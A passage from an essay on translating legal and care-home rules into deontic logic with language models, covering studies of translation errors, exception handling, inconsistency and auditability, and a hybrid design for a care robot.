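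Suppose the model translates the alarm rule as "alarm ⇒ hasFallen" and r2 as "residentOnFloor ⇒ ought to enter". The solver has no rule equating the two names, so the alarm never triggers r2. The robot stays in the corridor because the solver validly proves, from a faulty translation, that it ought to.

Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, found this kind of mistake when they had models translate part of an Australian telecommunications code. Most models invented several names for the statement that a supplier can resolve a complaint within 15 days, while the experts' version used one. There is a strong incentive to automate the work because an experienced person can encode only four or five pages a day.

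One of the best results came from a version of GPT-4o that Horner and colleagues had trained on other parts of the code. It produced 45 rules, 36 of which fully matched one of the experts' 52 rules, leaving 16 of the experts' rules without a full match. It labelled every duty, ban and permission correctly. Some of the models' unmatched rules were reasonable readings of the code that the experts had left out, so the score somewhat understates the quality of the models' rules.

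A solver would also accept other errors in the study. The code allows a supplier to close a complaint only under certain conditions. One translation included the permissions to close it but omitted the general ban, so a solver would treat closing any complaint as weakly permitted. In other translations, a permission depended on compliance with another clause, but no rule could establish that compliance, so the permission never applied. A program can easily search for conditions that no rule can establish, but it has no similar way to detect a missing ban, because the remaining rules are consistent.

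Horner and colleagues left out priorities because the code contained few of them, so their results do not show how often a model would rank r1 and r2 wrongly. In *From Statute to Control Flow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to this ranking, whether models attach each exception to the right rule. On a scale from 0 to 1 for the links between clauses, GPT-5.2 scored 0.22 on text without exceptions, 0.18 with one layer and 0.07 when exceptions had exceptions of their own. The scores are low partly because the model also has to pick out the right words in the source. But legally trained annotators who checked 200 drafts by a strong model found only 80 structurally correct, and only a quarter of the drafts with nested exceptions passed.

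Their format requires each exception to appear twice, as a condition of the special rule and as an exclusion from the general one. A program can then detect an exception that appears in only one of these places, but not one that the model overlooked altogether, because it will be missing from both.

Chen and colleagues also gave such a structure back to a model and let it decide the case without a solver. On legal questions that depended on an exception, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy rose from 25.7% to 32.0%, but GPT-4o-mini's fell from 42.2% to 38.0%, so a clearer statement of the rules doesn't reliably help if the model still has to apply them.

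Accuracy is also hard to define, because experts translate the same text differently. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders independently translated the same copyright provisions. About 3% of their rules agreed in meaning, rising to between 26% and 53% after the coders settled on common terms. A home that used this method would need somebody to approve the translated rules as its own policy. That person could feasibly approve the rules, which the model translates once, but not the facts, which it has to translate again whenever the situation changes.

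### Exceptions nobody wrote down

The best reason to leave the judgement to a model is that written rules miss exceptions nobody thought of, as particularists would expect. A language model that reads "the physiotherapist is with her, practising getting up" may well conclude that nobody needs help despite the alarm, whereas a robot with only r2 would walk in. Legal standards such as "reasonable notice" raise a similar difficulty because somebody has to judge what is reasonable before a solver can apply the rule. Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude such standards from what their format can settle.

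The solver-checked tests provide very little evidence about this advantage. A solver can verify only answers that follow from written rules, and the tests use invented words to prevent a model from using what it knows about the world. A model's score may therefore not predict whether it would recognise the physiotherapy session. Measuring that would require realistic cases and human judges, who would sometimes disagree.

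The main objection is that a model's verdicts are harder to audit. When a rule-based robot makes a mistake, the staff can find the rule responsible, change it and check that the next verdict is different. A model's answer can include a reason, but some of GPT-5-mini's answers correctly describe a fact's effect and still give a verdict that doesn't reflect it. Correcting the stated reason may therefore not change the next verdict.

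The verdicts are not always consistent either. Horner and colleagues got varying translations even with settings meant to make the output repeatable. Chen and colleagues gave models the same provisions in Chinese and in official English translation, and the best model's two versions scored only 0.38 out of 1 for structural agreement. Two residents could therefore be treated differently because their nurses described the same situation in different languages. By contrast, SocialBot's fixed rules produce the same reply to the same instructions, even where that reply is debatable.

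A designer can use a language model to look for missing exceptions without letting it decide alone. The solver derives "enter" from r2, and the model processes the full description and lists anything that might make the case unusual. If the list includes the physiotherapist, the robot can call through the door or ask a nurse before going in. If nobody answers, the robot should enter, because an unnecessary interruption does less harm than leaving someone on the floor. The staff can then decide whether to add a rule for physiotherapy sessions, so that the robot no longer relies on the model to detect them.
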